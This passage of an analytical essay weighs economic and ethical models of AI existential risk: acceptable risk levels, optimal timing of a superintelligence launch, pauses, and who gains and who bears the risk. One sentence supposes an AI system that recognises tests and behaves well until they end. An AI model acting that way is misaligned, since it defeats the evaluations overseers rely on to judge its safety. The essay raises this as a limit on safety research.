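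The calculation counts all of the extra years as a benefit of AI. If ordinary medicine would eventually provide some of them, or if researchers could find the same cures more safely with narrow AI tools, the extra years would justify a smaller risk from superintelligence.

### Growth without AI, and time to prepare

In the first model, people who switch AI off never grow richer, which makes AI look better than it should. Tom Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, allowed 2 percent growth without AI and spread the risk over time. With a gamma close to 1, 10 percent growth from AI and a yearly risk of 1 percent, the best period for running AI fell from 37 years to 15, which lowered the total risk from about 31 percent to 14 percent. The change was smaller when AI brought 30 percent growth, because 2 percent growth is then a poor substitute.

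Houlden also asked whether a six-month pause would be worthwhile if it cut the yearly risk from 1 percent to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. With AI growth of 30 percent, it usually was not, because people lost half a year of very fast growth. The pause helped only if returns to consumption diminished slowly and either the planner discounted the future little or the pause cut the risk to 0.9 percent. The possible gain was up to 3.27 percent of the value of the future, while the possible loss was around 0.4 percent.

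Finally, Houlden let the planner choose the length of the pause, with the risk falling by 10 or 20 percent for every year of waiting. The original table listed pauses of 5 and 13 years in some cases and zero in many others. Houlden added a correction in August 2025 because the code had stopped at answers that were better than similar ones but not the best overall. New code gives pauses for some of the settings. The original table is still in the post, but its zeros are not good evidence that a pause would be useless. Houlden also warns that waiting makes AI safer only if people use the time for safety research.

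### Who is the planner?

No single planner will make this decision. Jones told SIEPR that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. Competition could also lead companies to build AI that even they consider not worth the risk. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. Above a certain market size, the firms race to AGI even though reaching it has a negative expected value. Jones's limits are for the risk a planner should accept, which may be far below the risk that a race would produce.

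The planner also gives little weight to the distant future. If each year is equally good, then at the second model's combined rate of 2 percent a year, everything more than a century from now makes up only about 14 percent of the total. Jones acknowledges that his planner treats a 10 percent chance of human extinction like the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, because it also prevents all later generations from existing.

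Caring more about future generations can lower or raise the acceptable risk. When Jones reduced the discount rate by about one and a half percentage points, the highest acceptable risk in exchange for infinite wealth fell from 7.1 to 3.1 percent for a gamma of 2. The same reduction raised it from 30 to 91 percent when AI also halved the death rate, because every later generation would enjoy the longer lives. He held the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths also made the population grow faster.

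The acceptable risk therefore depends heavily on how the planner values a larger population. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, a blog post by harsimony (2024), starts with a version of the model that allows a 30 percent risk. This limit rises to 52 percent if AI raises population growth from 1 to 2 percent a year. If each additional person counts for less as the population grows, the limit is 36 or 8 percent, depending on how quickly that value diminishes.

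Jones's planner faces no danger of extinction without AI, so the model may understate the risk of refusing it. Aschenbrenner suggests that humanity may be living through a "time of perils", able to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend much on safety. If so, faster growth would raise the risk at first but improve the chances of survival in the long run. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reply that the risk from misaligned AI appears to be several orders of magnitude greater than the other risks AI might reduce. Their reply depends on how likely misalignment is, which optimists and pessimists dispute.

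### Why another model allows only 0.28 percent

Growiec and Prettner ask nearly the same question as Jones but reach a much stricter answer. With a gamma of 1.5, a discount rate of 3 percent and AI growth of 30 percent a year, their planner should accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28 percent. (One passage gives the figure as 0.0028 percent, but their table and discussion support 0.28.) With a gamma of 1, the limit is 45 percent. They consider gamma values above 1 more realistic and conclude that a planner would probably avoid AI unless it was almost completely safe.

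Gamma explains only part of this strictness. Jones sets the utility of life so that a year of life is worth six years' consumption, while Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at a minimum level of subsistence. Their results are consistent with people today consuming about 47,000 times that minimum. At a gamma of 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years' consumption. With Jones's value of six and nothing else changed, their limit would rise from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent.

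Neither choice is fully convincing. A value of 430 years' consumption is far above the figures that governments use, but Jones's curve has implausible implications for poor people. If gamma is 2, utility falls to zero at about $5,700 a year, a seventh of American consumption, and life on less than that would be worse than death. Billions of people live on less and plainly want to go on living. The curve may still describe how Americans would value becoming richer, but it is a poor guide for a planner meant to represent everybody.

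### Paying to lower the risk

A risk may be low enough to accept and still be worth reducing. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) assumes that somebody will build advanced AI and asks how much people should pay to make it safer. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than the country's yearly output per person.

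His main example assumes a gamma of 2 and a 1 percent risk of extinction over ten years, and that spending could remove up to half of that risk. A planner who ignored future generations should spend 15.8 percent of national output every year, which would lower the risk to 0.67 percent. Across ten million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1 percent. It was zero in a third of them, where the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. If the planner also cared about as many future people as are alive today, the best amount in the main example rose to 29.5 percent. In the earlier model, a planner with the same gamma would accept any risk up to 4.9 percent, so the same person could favour both building AI and spending enormous amounts on safety.

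Any estimate of how much safety the money would buy is a guess. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) builds a model around this uncertainty, in which a company divides its computing power between customers, new capabilities and safety research. The scenario's numbers come from the AI Futures Project, including a 75 percent chance that people permanently lose control if the company spends 18 months developing AI at full speed.

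Gan's company first puts all its computing power into safety research, then carries out the development it would otherwise have done. Because its computing power doubles every six months, a company that starts a year late can develop AI at the original pace with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and use the spare computers for more safety research. Even if that research is only just productive enough to keep the danger under a set monthly limit, the risk falls to 8 percent. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services. If losing control were as bad as extinction, an 8 percent risk would still be too high for Jones's planner with a gamma of 2 if AI brought no health benefits, but well within the planner's limit if AI halved the death rate.

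### How gamma divides people who agree on the risk

Jones's second model compares adopting AI with never adopting it, and leaves out the option of waiting. In this model, two people can reach opposite conclusions even if they disagree only about gamma, which reflects how much rich people gain from becoming richer. Suppose both expect AI to bring 10 percent growth, no extra years of life and a 10 percent risk of extinction. With a gamma of 1, the highest risk worth accepting is 35 percent, so the first person should go ahead. With a gamma of 2, it is 4.9 percent, so the second should refuse.

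Measurements of gamma do not settle whether the benefits justify the risk. At a gamma of 1.5, which Growiec and Prettner call realistic, Jones's formula gives a limit of about 10 percent, which is also the bottom of Amodei's range for the risk. A slightly higher or lower gamma would therefore change the answer. Growiec and Prettner also caution that people's willingness to accept uneven consumption over their lives may be a poor guide to how much risk of extinction humanity should accept.

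The two people might still agree on what to do if one of their shared forecasts changed. If both came to expect AI to halve the death rate, their limits would be 57 and 29 percent, so both should accept the 10 percent risk.

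## If both claims are true, is it better to hurry or to wait?

Suppose that superintelligence would bring enormous benefits, that it might kill everyone, and that more research would make it safer. Waiting for that research would lower the risk, but people whom superintelligence could have saved would die in the meantime. How long it is best to wait depends partly on whose interests count. A person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who exist now, while an impersonal view also counts those of people who may exist in the future. Bostrom has written a paper from each view, 23 years apart, and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

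### "Astronomical Waste"

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) starts with what looks like an argument for haste. The Virgo Supercluster, the cluster of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars. If an advanced civilisation could support 10 billion people around each of them, 10²³ people could live there at once. Every second of delay in settling those stars would therefore lose more than 10 trillion possible lives. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

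Bostrom argued that someone who wants as many good lives as possible should want technology to advance safely rather than at top speed, because extinction would lose the whole future and a delay only a small part of it. Galaxies last for billions of years. If a good future would last one billion, starting it 10 million years late would lose 1 percent of it, and lowering the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would gain at least as much. That reduction is therefore worth a delay of over 10 million years. Realistic delays last years or decades, so Bostrom told utilitarians, who want to maximise total well-being, to concentrate on reducing existential risk.

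Waiting helps only while it still lowers the risk, so this doesn't mean that anyone should wait for millions of years. Suppose launching superintelligence today would carry a 20 percent risk, and safety research removes a fifth of the remaining risk every year. After 79 years, one more year of research would lower the risk by about one in a billion, which is also the share of a billion-year future that a year's delay loses. Other dangers shorten the wait. If they carry a 0.01 percent risk of extinction each year, as Ng guessed, and superintelligence would end them, the best wait is about 27 years.

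Bostrom also considered the person-affecting view in the 2003 paper. If nobody alive would see the stars settled, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then living. He called that a large disaster, but similar in scale to poverty and disease. But if new technology might extend their lives enormously, they would have a strong reason to want it soon, since they would have to survive until it arrived. On this view, a person has to weigh the danger of dying of old age against that of dying in a catastrophe.

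### Launch now or never

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, weighs hurrying against waiting. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom answers that everyone alive today will also die if nobody does; about 170,000 people die every day.

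In his simplest model, Bostrom compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left, roughly the difference between global life expectancy (73) and the median age (a little over 30). Bostrom assumes that with it, medicine could keep everyone's annual risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007).

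If the launch kills everyone with probability x, life expectancy becomes (1 − x) × 1,400 years. This is more than 40 years when

x < 1 − 40/1,400 = 97.1 percent.

If superintelligence extended the average remaining life only from 40 to 60 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33.3 percent. Both limits would be higher if superintelligence also improved people's quality of life.

| Years left after a successful launch | Life as good as now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
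|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

These limits follow from the break-even formula G/(G + L), where the gain G is 1,360 or 20 years and the loss L is 40 years. The first limit is much higher than Jones's limits mainly because Bostrom assumes the death rate falls by a factor of 35, while Jones assumes it halves at most, and because Jones discounts the future.

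The 97 percent figure applies only when the alternative is "never". A patient who would accept a 50 percent risk rather than never have an operation may still prefer to wait a year for a better surgeon.

### When does waiting pay?

Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch, m₁ the much lower rate after a successful launch, and P the risk of catastrophe if the launch happened today. After a successful launch, a person can expect to live another 1/m₁ years.

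Delaying the launch by a year has three effects on that person. She gets one more ordinary year of life. She has a chance m₀ of dying before the launch, which would cost her a 1 − P chance of 1/m₁ years. And the risk of the launch falls by some amount d, which is worth d/m₁ years to her. Waiting pays if

1 + d/m₁ > m₀(1 − P)/m₁.

Multiplying by m₁ and rearranging gives

d > m₀(1 − P) − m₁.

Waiting is better as long as the risk falls each year by more than the chance of dying first and missing a successful launch, minus a small allowance for the extra year of ordinary life.

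With m₀ at 2.5 percent (1/40), m₁ at 0.07 percent and the risk falling by a fifth of itself each year, a launch that would start at 20 percent risk looks like this:

| Years waited | Risk at launch | Fall in risk from one more year | Fall needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 4.0 points | 1.9 points |
| 1 | 16.0% | 3.2 points | 2.0 points |
| 2 | 12.8% | 2.6 points | 2.1 points |
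| 3 | 10.2% | 2.0 points | 2.2 points |

Waiting stops being worthwhile after about three years. If the risk starts at 5 percent, waiting a year would lower it by only 1 point, less than the 2.3 points needed to justify the delay, so it would be better to launch at once.

Bostrom's appendix reaches the same condition by calculus. If the risk at time t is P₀e^(−rt), where P₀ is the risk today, expected years of life are

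E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t)(1 − P₀e^(−rt))/m₁.

The first term is life before the launch and the second is life after it. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best launch date:

t* = (1/r) × ln[P₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)].

If the risk falls by 20 percent a year, r is −ln 0.8, or 0.223. With a starting risk of 20 percent, the best wait, t*, is 3.2 years, by which time the risk has fallen to 9.8 percent. This wait raises life expectancy only from 1,120 to 1,169 years, because many people die before the launch. For any starting risk below 9.8 percent, t* is negative, so it is best to launch now.

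The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* fit this formula, except for one apparent error. For a 95 percent risk that falls by 1 percent of its current value each year, the paper lists a wait of 14.3 years, but the formula gives about 31.

A more important problem is the death rate. Bostrom chose 2.5 percent a year to match an average of 40 remaining years, but most people would die towards the end of those 40 years. The 170,000 daily deaths that he cites add up to about 62 million a year, or less than 0.8 percent of the world's population, so the model makes the first few years of waiting more than three times too deadly. With the real rate in the condition, the best wait is seven or eight years instead of three if the risk starts at 20 percent, and about two years instead of none if it starts at 5 percent. The model exaggerates the case for launching immediately, although even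 the corrected waits are short compared with those on the impersonal view.

### Discounting, quality of life and the worst off

Bostrom adds complications to the model one at a time. The table shows the best waiting time when safety research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year. Each row includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Model | Risk starts at 5% | At 20% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
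| Length of life only | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Future discounted by 3% a year | Launch now | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after launch twice as good | Launch now | Launch now | 6.7 years |
| Each extra year of life worth less than the last | Launch now | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting means caring less about a year of life simply because it comes later. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, 1,400 years of life count as 33 and 40 years count as 18. People then have less to gain from a launch, so waiting makes more sense. Discounting has a far larger effect on the choice between launching now and never launching, where it lowers the highest risk worth taking from 97 to 44 percent.

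The better life would be after the launch, the more reason people have to reach it soon, which shortens the best wait, but only up to a point. With the discounting and rate of safety progress in the table, launching at once is never best if the risk is above about 34 percent, however good life would become, because people also have more to lose if the launch kills them. If the improvement in quality is large enough, discounting favors launching earlier rather than later, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

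The last row reflects the kind of caution that would stop most people from tossing a coin to decide whether their remaining life doubles or ends immediately. Bostrom takes his estimate of this caution from studies in health economics, but those studies dealt with ordinary lifespans, and nobody knows how people would value their thousandth year.

Giving priority to the worst off favors a shorter wait, since people who are old, ill or poor generally have less to lose and less time to spare. This doesn't hold if a life is full at about 70 and gains little from going on, because then the young have the most at stake, and they have time to wait. Bostrom replies that extra years seem unattractive at 80 now because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of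 a year of life to have excellent health for the rest of it. This is good evidence that old people want to go on living, but not that they want to live for another thousand years.

### Move fast, then pause

Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after AGI becomes available, because researchers could then test the real system and use it to help with their work. He calls this a "safety windfall" and expects it to run out as researchers solve the easier problems.

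In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away. Until then, research removes 5 percent of the remaining risk each year. Once AGI exists, the rate rises to 70 percent a year for about four months, then falls to 25 percent for the next year, 5 percent for the five years after that, and 2 percent from then on. Those first four months would cut the remaining risk by 30 percent, more than the 23 percent cut over the previous five years.

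If the risk starts at 20 percent and nobody can change the date of AGI, the best plan is to pause for about nine months once it arrives. If people could speed up its arrival, the best plan would be to get AGI immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. The risk at launch would be about 10.5 percent instead of 9.4, but the launch would come four and a half years sooner. Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But if the risk starts at 80 percent, the best plan in this scenario is to let AGI arrive on its original schedule, in five years, and then pause for more than two.

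The advice relies on the windfall, for which Bostrom gives plausible reasons but no measurements. If a system recognised tests and behaved well until they ended, access to it would teach researchers much less. Hurrying to AGI could also make it harder to pause afterwards. Companies that have raced to AGI will arrive close together, and Bostrom notes that the leader is now only a few months ahead. A pause of 1.3 years would be several times longer than that lead, so the leader would lose it unless its rivals paused too.

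He also models what people should do if they must learn the risk from tests. In this model, a system with a 20 percent risk of causing a catastrophe fails a test 20 percent of the time, so a single pass is weak evidence of safety. The best policy is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and to hold back if it fails. Testing can delay the launch or bring it forward. In one scenario, it delays the average launch from 3.9 to about 5 years after AGI and lowers the average risk from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. In another, it brings the launch forward by two years, and the risk rises from 15.4 to 16.9 percent.

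Better medicine would make waiting less deadly. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that age-related decline will slow by 90 percent within five years, without AGI. They might then put off the launch for 50 years and face a lower risk of death over that time than they would from waiting 10 years today. If narrow tools or a Scientist AI could supply such treatments safely, the cures on Amodei's list would become a reason to delay superintelligence. Bostrom treats this as a variation on his main model and doesn't estimate how likely it is, which is a serious omission because death from disease and ageing is the main harm of waiting in his paper.

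### Is a 97 percent risk acceptable?

Some readers took Bostrom to mean that people should accept a 97 percent risk of extinction. He replied that the figure is only the point where life expectancy stops rising under the model's assumptions, and that the simple model ignores considerations such as how gains are distributed and whether later years are worth as much as earlier ones. He states in the paper that the analysis doesn't by itself support any policy.

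One critic sharpened the objection by imagining a government that kills 97 percent of the population, chosen at random, and gives the rest 1,400 years of life. Almost everyone would find this monstrous, but the simple model gives it the same value as a gamble with a 97 percent chance that everyone dies. A footnote in the paper even allows readers to treat the risk as the expected share of people killed. Anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the gamble is worse than the massacre, because survivors of the massacre could still have children.

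Bostrom answered that deliberately killing people may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to advance is not, and that the massacre would leave people with extremely unequal lives. Both points are reasonable and help explain why the massacre would be wrong. But they rely on considerations other than average life expectancy, which confirms that raising it isn't enough to make a risk acceptable.

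### Future people and the survival of the world

The most common complaint about *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is that it leaves out everyone who isn't alive yet. A commenter on the online version pointed out that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have staked everything on a tiny chance of immortality, in which case humanity might have died out long ago. The objection is strong because the person-affecting view applies to every generation as much as to the present one. If each generation has 40 years left and may gamble with the existence of all later ones, one will probably lose eventually.

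Bostrom calls the person-affecting view a possible part of a more complex view, without claiming that it is correct. He thinks it is worth studying separately because ethics may be too complicated to analyse all at once. He has also argued that governments act more in line with it than with the impersonal view, since they spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live thousands of years from now. That seems true of most budgets, but a government can spend little on people in the distant future and still care whether there will be any.

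Another commenter objected that people alive now want more than long and pleasant lives. They also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours a later launch, while concern for ageing parents favours an earlier one, so the two may roughly cancel out. No similar concern offsets the wish for the world to survive. He agreed that this wish would need a separate analysis of how to minimise existential risk, which he has set aside and may never write.

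A person who cares nine times as much about her own lifespan as about humanity's future may want a much longer delay than one who cares only about herself. In the example where the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a fifth each year, launching after 3.2 years gives the longest life expectancy, 1,169 years. If people would give up a tenth of that to make humanity more likely to survive, they could wait about 11 years, and the risk at launch would fall from 9.8 to 1.7 percent.

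### Häggström's critique

Häggström says that Bostrom has influenced his thinking about AI as much as almost anyone, but in *Full speed ahead!* he calls Bostrom's conclusion reckless. He observes that in some versions of Bostrom's model, people should launch immediately even at a 95 percent risk of catastrophe.

That case is less shocking than it sounds, because it assumes that waiting would reduce the risk very slowly or not at all. The result also depends on how much people discount the future. If the risk never falls and they apply an ordinary discount rate of 3 percent a year, the best choice at 95 percent changes from launching now to never launching. A model this sensitive is a poor basis for such a decision, so Häggström has reason to fear that policymakers might take its results literally.

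He also objects to Bostrom's remark that the impersonal view must wait for future work, calling it a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown conclusions his paper encourages. Bostrom has written a great deal from the impersonal view since 2003, so he is hardly hiding it. But the objection has some merit, because Bostrom ends the same paragraph in which he denies supporting any policy by advising a quick move towards AGI.

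Häggström's most important objection is about consent. A surgeon needs the patient's permission, and in this case everyone is a patient. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree first. He thinks requiring everyone to agree would amount to a ban, which even he finds excessive. He suspects that most people would not even take seriously an offer of a thousand years of life at a 1 percent risk of an AI apocalypse.

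In reply to a commenter with a similar worry, Bostrom wrote that a patient who makes the final decision may still want someone to work out the trade-offs. He added that people can study the consequences of a choice regardless of who ought to make it, and that the processes that determine the outcome will probably be neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate anyway. This adequately defends doing the calculation, but not a company's right to act on the result. A company that launched superintelligence because its own calculation came out positive would be exposing eight billion people to a risk they had not agreed to.

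### Pauses that go wrong

The models treat the launch date as a dial that somebody can turn. In reality people would have to bring about a delay through company decisions, laws or treaties, and Bostrom lists many ways in which these could backfire:

- a pause might come too early, so that people conclude it was pointless and refuse a later one that would have helped;
- development might move to secret programmes, armies or less careful countries;
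- chips and algorithms might keep improving, so that AI leaps forward when the pause ends;
- enforcement might require a dangerously powerful system of surveillance and control;
- a short pause might harden into a permanent ban.

He most favours a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead on extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new authority and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium could last longer, but it might drive the work into the military or continue after it had served its purpose. An international ban could close some of those loopholes, though strict enforcement would leave nowhere for development to continue if the ban became permanent.

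The list gives no probabilities, and hurrying has its own risks. Several of the dangers are reasons to design a pause well or start it later, as Bostrom himself suggests. They also show that the yearly fall in risk, d, depends on who pauses and how. It could be large if every leading company stopped and worked on safety, close to zero if one company stopped alone, and negative if a ban gave the lead to somebody more reckless.

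### How quickly does waiting lower the risk?

Two people can agree about the benefits of superintelligence, the present risk and the value of a life, and still disagree about whether to hurry, because they expect safety research to progress at different speeds. Bostrom's formula gives the slowest rate of progress at which any waiting is worthwhile for people alive today.

| Risk if launched today | Share of the risk that a year's wait must remove |
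|---|---|
| 5% | 37% |
| 10% | 20% |
| 20% | 9% |
| 25% | 7% |
| 50% | 2% |

At a 20 percent risk, someone who expects each year of research to remove 5 percent of the danger should launch now, while someone who expects it to remove 20 percent should wait about three years. Amodei's range for the risk is 10 to 25 percent. At 10 percent, waiting is better if a year of research removes more than 20 percent of the danger, and at 25 percent, if it removes more than 7 percent. Correcting for the real death rate would lower all these thresholds, but people with estimates on either side of them would still disagree about whether to wait.

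The best wait is longest when research reduces the danger at a moderate pace. If the risk starts at 50 percent, the best wait is zero when research removes 1 percent of the danger each year, 9.4 years when it removes 10 percent, and less than two years when it removes 90 percent. This is because waiting gains little when research is very slow, and most of the danger is soon gone when it is very fast.

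The rate also affects how much the choice between the two moral views matters. The next table uses a starting risk of 20 percent and, for the impersonal view, an assumed 0.01 percent annual risk of extinction from other dangers until the launch.

| | Research removes 5% of the risk a year | Research removes 20% a year |
|---|---|---|
| **Person-affecting view** | Launch now | Wait 3 years |
| **Impersonal view** | Wait 90 years | Wait 27 years |

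If progress is slow, someone who counts only present people gives up on waiting, while someone who also counts future people waits much longer. Neither person's values change between the two columns, but their disagreement grows from 24 years to 90. If waiting didn't lower the risk at all, neither would have a reason to postpone a launch that was going to happen anyway.

Neither "AI could cure most diseases" nor "there is a 20 percent chance that AI kills everyone" contains any information about how quickly waiting would reduce the risk. People who conclude from the second claim that we should stop are assuming that stopping would help, while those who conclude from the first that we should hurry are assuming that it wouldn't help enough. In their models, Houlden assumes falls of 10 or 20 percent for each year of waiting and Bostrom assumes a range from zero to 99 percent, but neither measured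 the rate.

Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty of unlimited length but seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, and that they suggest using the time to create genetically enhanced geniuses who could solve the problem. On their view, a decade of ordinary safety research might remove very little of the risk, and a long delay would be worthwhile mainly because it could produce better researchers. An optimist might accept their estimate of today's risk but still reject the delay, because they think engineers will learn more from two years with a real AGI than from fifty years without one.

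## Who would receive the benefits, and who would bear the risk?

A gamble can be good for the world as a whole but bad for most people, so an optimist about the total gains and a pessimist about what an ordinary person would gain may both be right. Jones avoids this problem by imagining a single planner who wants the best for everybody, and Bostrom mostly avoids it by studying an average person. But real people differ in how much they would gain from AI, how soon they need it and how much they have to lose.

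### An example with invented numbers

In economics, an externality is a harm or benefit to people who took no part in the decision that caused it. For example, a factory saves money by dumping waste in a river, and the people downstream get dirty water.

Suppose a company has to decide whether to launch an advanced AI system. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| | If it goes well | If it goes badly | Expected value at 10% risk | Highest risk worth taking |
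|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | +100 | −10 | +89 | 91% |
| Everyone else | +20 | −500 | −32 | 3.8% |
| Total | +120 | −510 | +57 | 19% |

The developer's expected net benefit is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 10 = 89, and everyone else's is 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 500 = −32. The total is 57, so someone who cares only about the total should approve the launch, but people outside the company have good reason to object.

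The last column comes from the break-even formula, G/(G + L). If the risk is between 3.8 and 19 percent, the launch is worthwhile in total but bad for everyone except the developer. If it is between 19 and 91 percent, the launch is bad in total, but the developer still expects to profit.

The developer also has too little reason to spend money on safety. Suppose a precaution costs 10 and halves the risk to 5 percent. It would be worth 31.5 to everyone combined but only 5.5 to the developer, who would therefore skip it.

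A loss of 10 is realistic for a disaster that the company's owners survive, because they can lose no more than they invested. In an extinction they would die too, so the risks and benefits would be less unequally shared. But a founder would still be risking one life, the same as everyone else, for a much larger potential gain.

### Developers and the public

Someone who mainly wants to survive may accept a larger risk than is best for humanity. A simple model of when to launch a superintelligence shows why. It assumes that a successful launch would end all other threats and that safety research removes a share r of the launch risk every year. Each year before the launch, something else destroys the decision-maker with probability b.

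Much as in Bostrom's model, waiting pays while the launch risk, P, falls each year by more than the chance of missing a successful launch. The yearly fall is about rP and the chance of missing out is about b(1 − P). These are equal when

P = b/(b + r).

It is best to wait until the risk has fallen to this level and then launch. The table assumes that research removes 10 percent of the risk each year.

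| Whose survival counts | Assumed yearly danger without superintelligence | Highest launch risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity | 0.1% | 1% |
| A government that fears nuclear war | 1% | 9% |
| An 80-year-old | 5% | 33% |

The government judges AI correctly but still accepts nine times as much risk as humanity should, because it also faces dangers, such as defeat in a war, that humanity would survive. A company can be in the same position. If it had a 20 percent chance of going bankrupt each year, and its managers cared only about keeping it alive, they would launch AI at a risk of 67 percent.

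Progress in safety can tempt such actors to launch early. Suppose the risk is 12 percent, so the government in the table is waiting, and then a new technique lowers the risk to 8 percent. The government launches immediately, although humanity would be better off if it waited until the risk fell to 1 percent. But without the technique, the government would have launched about three years later at a risk of 9 percent, which is worse. The technique therefore does harm only if something better would have happened during those three years, such as a treaty that stopped the launch.

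### Old and young

Old people have more to gain from an earlier launch because they are more likely to die before a late cure arrives. In rich countries, about one in twenty 80-year-olds dies within a year, compared with roughly one in a thousand people in their twenties. By the formula, if each thought only of her own survival, an 80-year-old woman should want a launch at a 20 percent risk, while her granddaughter should want to wait about 30 years, until the risk has fallen to 1 percent.

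They could agree completely about the technology. Bostrom's suggestion to give priority to the worst off would strengthen the grandmother's claim. But many grandmothers would refuse to let a grandchild take a 20 percent risk of dying for their sake, and the formula doesn't include that preference.

### Rich and poor countries

People in poor countries could gain the most from faster AI development. They die younger, often of diseases that doctors elsewhere can cure, and extra income is worth more to someone who has little. But they benefit only if AI's products reach them. Drug combinations made HIV treatable in rich countries from 1996, but few Africans could get them until well into the 2000s.

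In 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, published a survey of 350 foreign policy experts about what they expected by 2035. Brandt and Segal report in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* that 68 percent expected the productivity gains from AI to concentrate in advanced economies or among a small number of private actors. Sixty-four percent said that the Global South, meaning the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America, would benefit meaningfully only if developers built AI with much less data, energy and computing power.

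The 68 percent figure combines two quite different futures. Gains to all advanced economies would reach more than a billion people, while gains to a few companies might reach very few. Foreign policy experts also have no special skill at forecasting productivity. Still, 54 percent of them expected the ability to build frontier AI to spread to dozens of states and other groups, so at least some must have thought the technology would spread more widely than the gains.

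Extinction would affect everyone, but not everyone would share in the profits from AI. Suppose two people each have 40 years left to live. If AI succeeds, the one in a rich country gains 20 more years, and the one in a poor country gains only 4 because the treatments arrive late. Judged by expected years of life, the first should accept a risk of up to 33 percent and the second a risk of up to 9 percent. A 10 percent risk is therefore worth taking for the first person but not for the second. Getting the treatments to poor countries sooner would raise the risk the second person should accept, without making AI any safer.

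### Altman and Dalio on lost jobs

AI may divide people within a country just as sharply. Koçak and colleagues compared what Sam Altman and Ray Dalio, the founder of the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates, said about work in separate podcast interviews. Both men expect AI to eliminate jobs. Altman thinks it will also create and improve jobs. He expects the change to make society richer and sees it as no cause for concern. Dalio thinks automation will benefit people on average but will cause dangerous inequality, and he wants an emergency plan for the people it displaces.

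Two of the disagreements between Altman and Dalio are about cause and effect. Altman expects the gains to spread broadly and displaced workers to recover without special policies, while Dalio expects neither. Data on wages and employment could eventually show who is right.

Their other two disagreements are about values: whether the change is desirable, given the harm to social stability, and whether a change that helps people on average calls for urgent help for those it hurts. If ten people each gain 10 and an eleventh loses 50, the average gain is about 4.5. Altman and Dalio could both accept that figure and still disagree about what the people who gained owe the person who lost.

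This pair is unusual because it raises a question about values. In the whole debate about jobs, only about 7 percent of the root disagreements concerned values, and nearly half concerned forecasts. But when the possible loss is death, it is harder to avoid the question of what winners owe to losers.

### Present and future people

Future people have little to gain from faster AI development. If AI cures ageing in 2060 instead of 2030, millions of people alive now will die in between, but the delay won't shorten the life of a woman born in 2150. She may even be better off, because her ancestors had 30 more years to make AI safe. Faster development would benefit her if it averted another serious danger, such as a war in 2050 that would have killed everyone and prevented her from being born.

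Philosophers dispute whether extinction would harm people who are never born because of it. The dispute matters less if the catastrophe leaves people alive but under the permanent control of machines. People born afterward would then live with the result of a risk that others took for their own benefit. They would be like people living downstream of a factory, except that they could not complain, vote or sue before the waste arrived.

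### The argument from consent

Some people think it is wrong to impose a risk of death on people for gains they did not ask for. On this view, the launch would be wrong even if everyone else's expected value were +32 instead of −32.

Taken literally, a rule against exposing people to risk without their consent would forbid driving to work. Brakes sometimes fail, as Endörfer (2025) points out in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, and pedestrians have not agreed to take that chance. A workable rule therefore has to distinguish acceptable risks from unacceptable ones.

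Many writers on risk have adopted a test proposed by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. In his theory, contractualism, an action is wrong if it would break any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People may object to a principle only because of what it does to them individually, so they cannot add their complaints together. It is unreasonable to reject a principle if every alternative would burden someone else much more. For example, it is wrong to kill one person to spare ten million people a slight discomfort, because that person's complaint is much stronger than any one of theirs. Under contractualism, the total of +57 in the launch example therefore doesn't justify the launch.

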